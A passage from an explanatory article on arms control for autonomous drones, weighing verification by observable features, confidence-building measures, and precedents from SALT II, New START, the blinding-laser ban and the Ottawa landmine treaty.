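**Observable features.** Arms control can also limit features that inspectors can see and engineers can't change quickly, such as the size of a drone's warhead, how long it can fly, or how many drones one vehicle can launch. A drone with ten minutes of fuel can't search farmland for an hour, whatever its software. The SALT II treaty of 1979 took a similar approach to American and Soviet bombers. It required bombers that carried cruise missiles to look different from those that didn't, in ways related to their function, so that each side could tell them apart.

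Such limits also apply to piloted drones, which armies want in very large numbers. Ukraine would be very unlikely to accept shorter flights for all its drones so that inspectors could be more certain about a few. Small drones are also much easier than bombers to build in secret or to modify in a workshop.

Under **confidence-building measures**, states tell one another more without accepting limits. The American proposal for voluntary exchanges of practice is one example. In September the UN's disarmament research institute also ran workshops at which delegates worked through realistic scenarios, according to UNODA. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre have proposed an agreement on incidents between autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet agreement to stop the two countries' warships from colliding or provoking each other.

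Such an agreement could be useful between rivals who aren't at war, but it wouldn't help a farmer in a war that has already started. For example, if two rival navies send out robotic patrol boats in peacetime, each would want to know how the other's boats respond to a warning signal.

### Missiles, lasers and landmines

Nuclear arms control had the strictest verification. New START, between the United States and Russia, allowed each side up to 18 on-site inspections a year and required them to exchange data about their missiles and bombers. This worked because there were only two parties, and the weapons were large, few and expensive. Even so, Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and the treaty expired in February 2026. Very little of this verification would work for cheap drones in dozens of countries.

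Governments have also made simpler promises about nuclear weapons. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should control the decision to use them. Nobody can verify compliance, but neither side gains much from breaking the promise, since a leader has good reason to keep that decision for himself. According to RBC-Ukraine, the United States said in Geneva that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had also discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons. A promise about those weapons would be less likely to hold, because an army whose radio links are jammed gains a great deal by letting its drones operate without human control.

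Campaigners like the ban on blinding lasers best as a precedent because states agreed on it in 1995, before armies had used such lasers widely. The ban has held up well without inspections, but it is narrow. It prohibits lasers designed to blind people permanently, which few armies badly wanted, and allows the more useful ones that measure distance or guide bombs.

That protocol also depends on what a weapon was designed for, the approach the expert group rejected for autonomous weapons. A test based on purpose would let a firm advertise its drones as supervised and mention the autonomous setting in the manual. A test based on capability closes that loophole but covers many more weapons, including defensive guns such as Phalanx. States that own these weapons are likely to accept only weaker rules as the definition expands.

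Landmines are the closest comparison because they also attack whatever sets them off, without a person deciding at that moment. States agreed on tighter rules for mines under the CCW in 1996, but many governments thought them too weak. Canada invited states to write a full ban on anti-personnel mines outside the convention, which they signed in Ottawa 14 months later. More than 160 states joined, though the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel did not. The parties destroyed tens of millions of mines, and the trade almost disappeared. Singapore's warning about a treaty without the major powers is therefore too pessimistic, at least for weapons whose use depends on trade and reputation.

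The Ottawa treaty bans one way of using a Claymore mine, not the mine itself. A soldier may set it off by hand but may not connect it to a tripwire, and some parties have removed the tripwire parts from their stocks. The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people borrows the treaty's language about a weapon that reacts to a person's "presence, proximity or contact". A drone's approval setting is much like the tripwire, except that a unit can change it back in seconds and inspectors cannot detect it by searching weapons stocks.

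In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided to leave the Ottawa Treaty, which bans anti-personnel mines, because they feared a Russian attack and thought mines might help to stop it. They would face the same choice under a treaty banning autonomous drones, which they would probably find harder to give up than mines.
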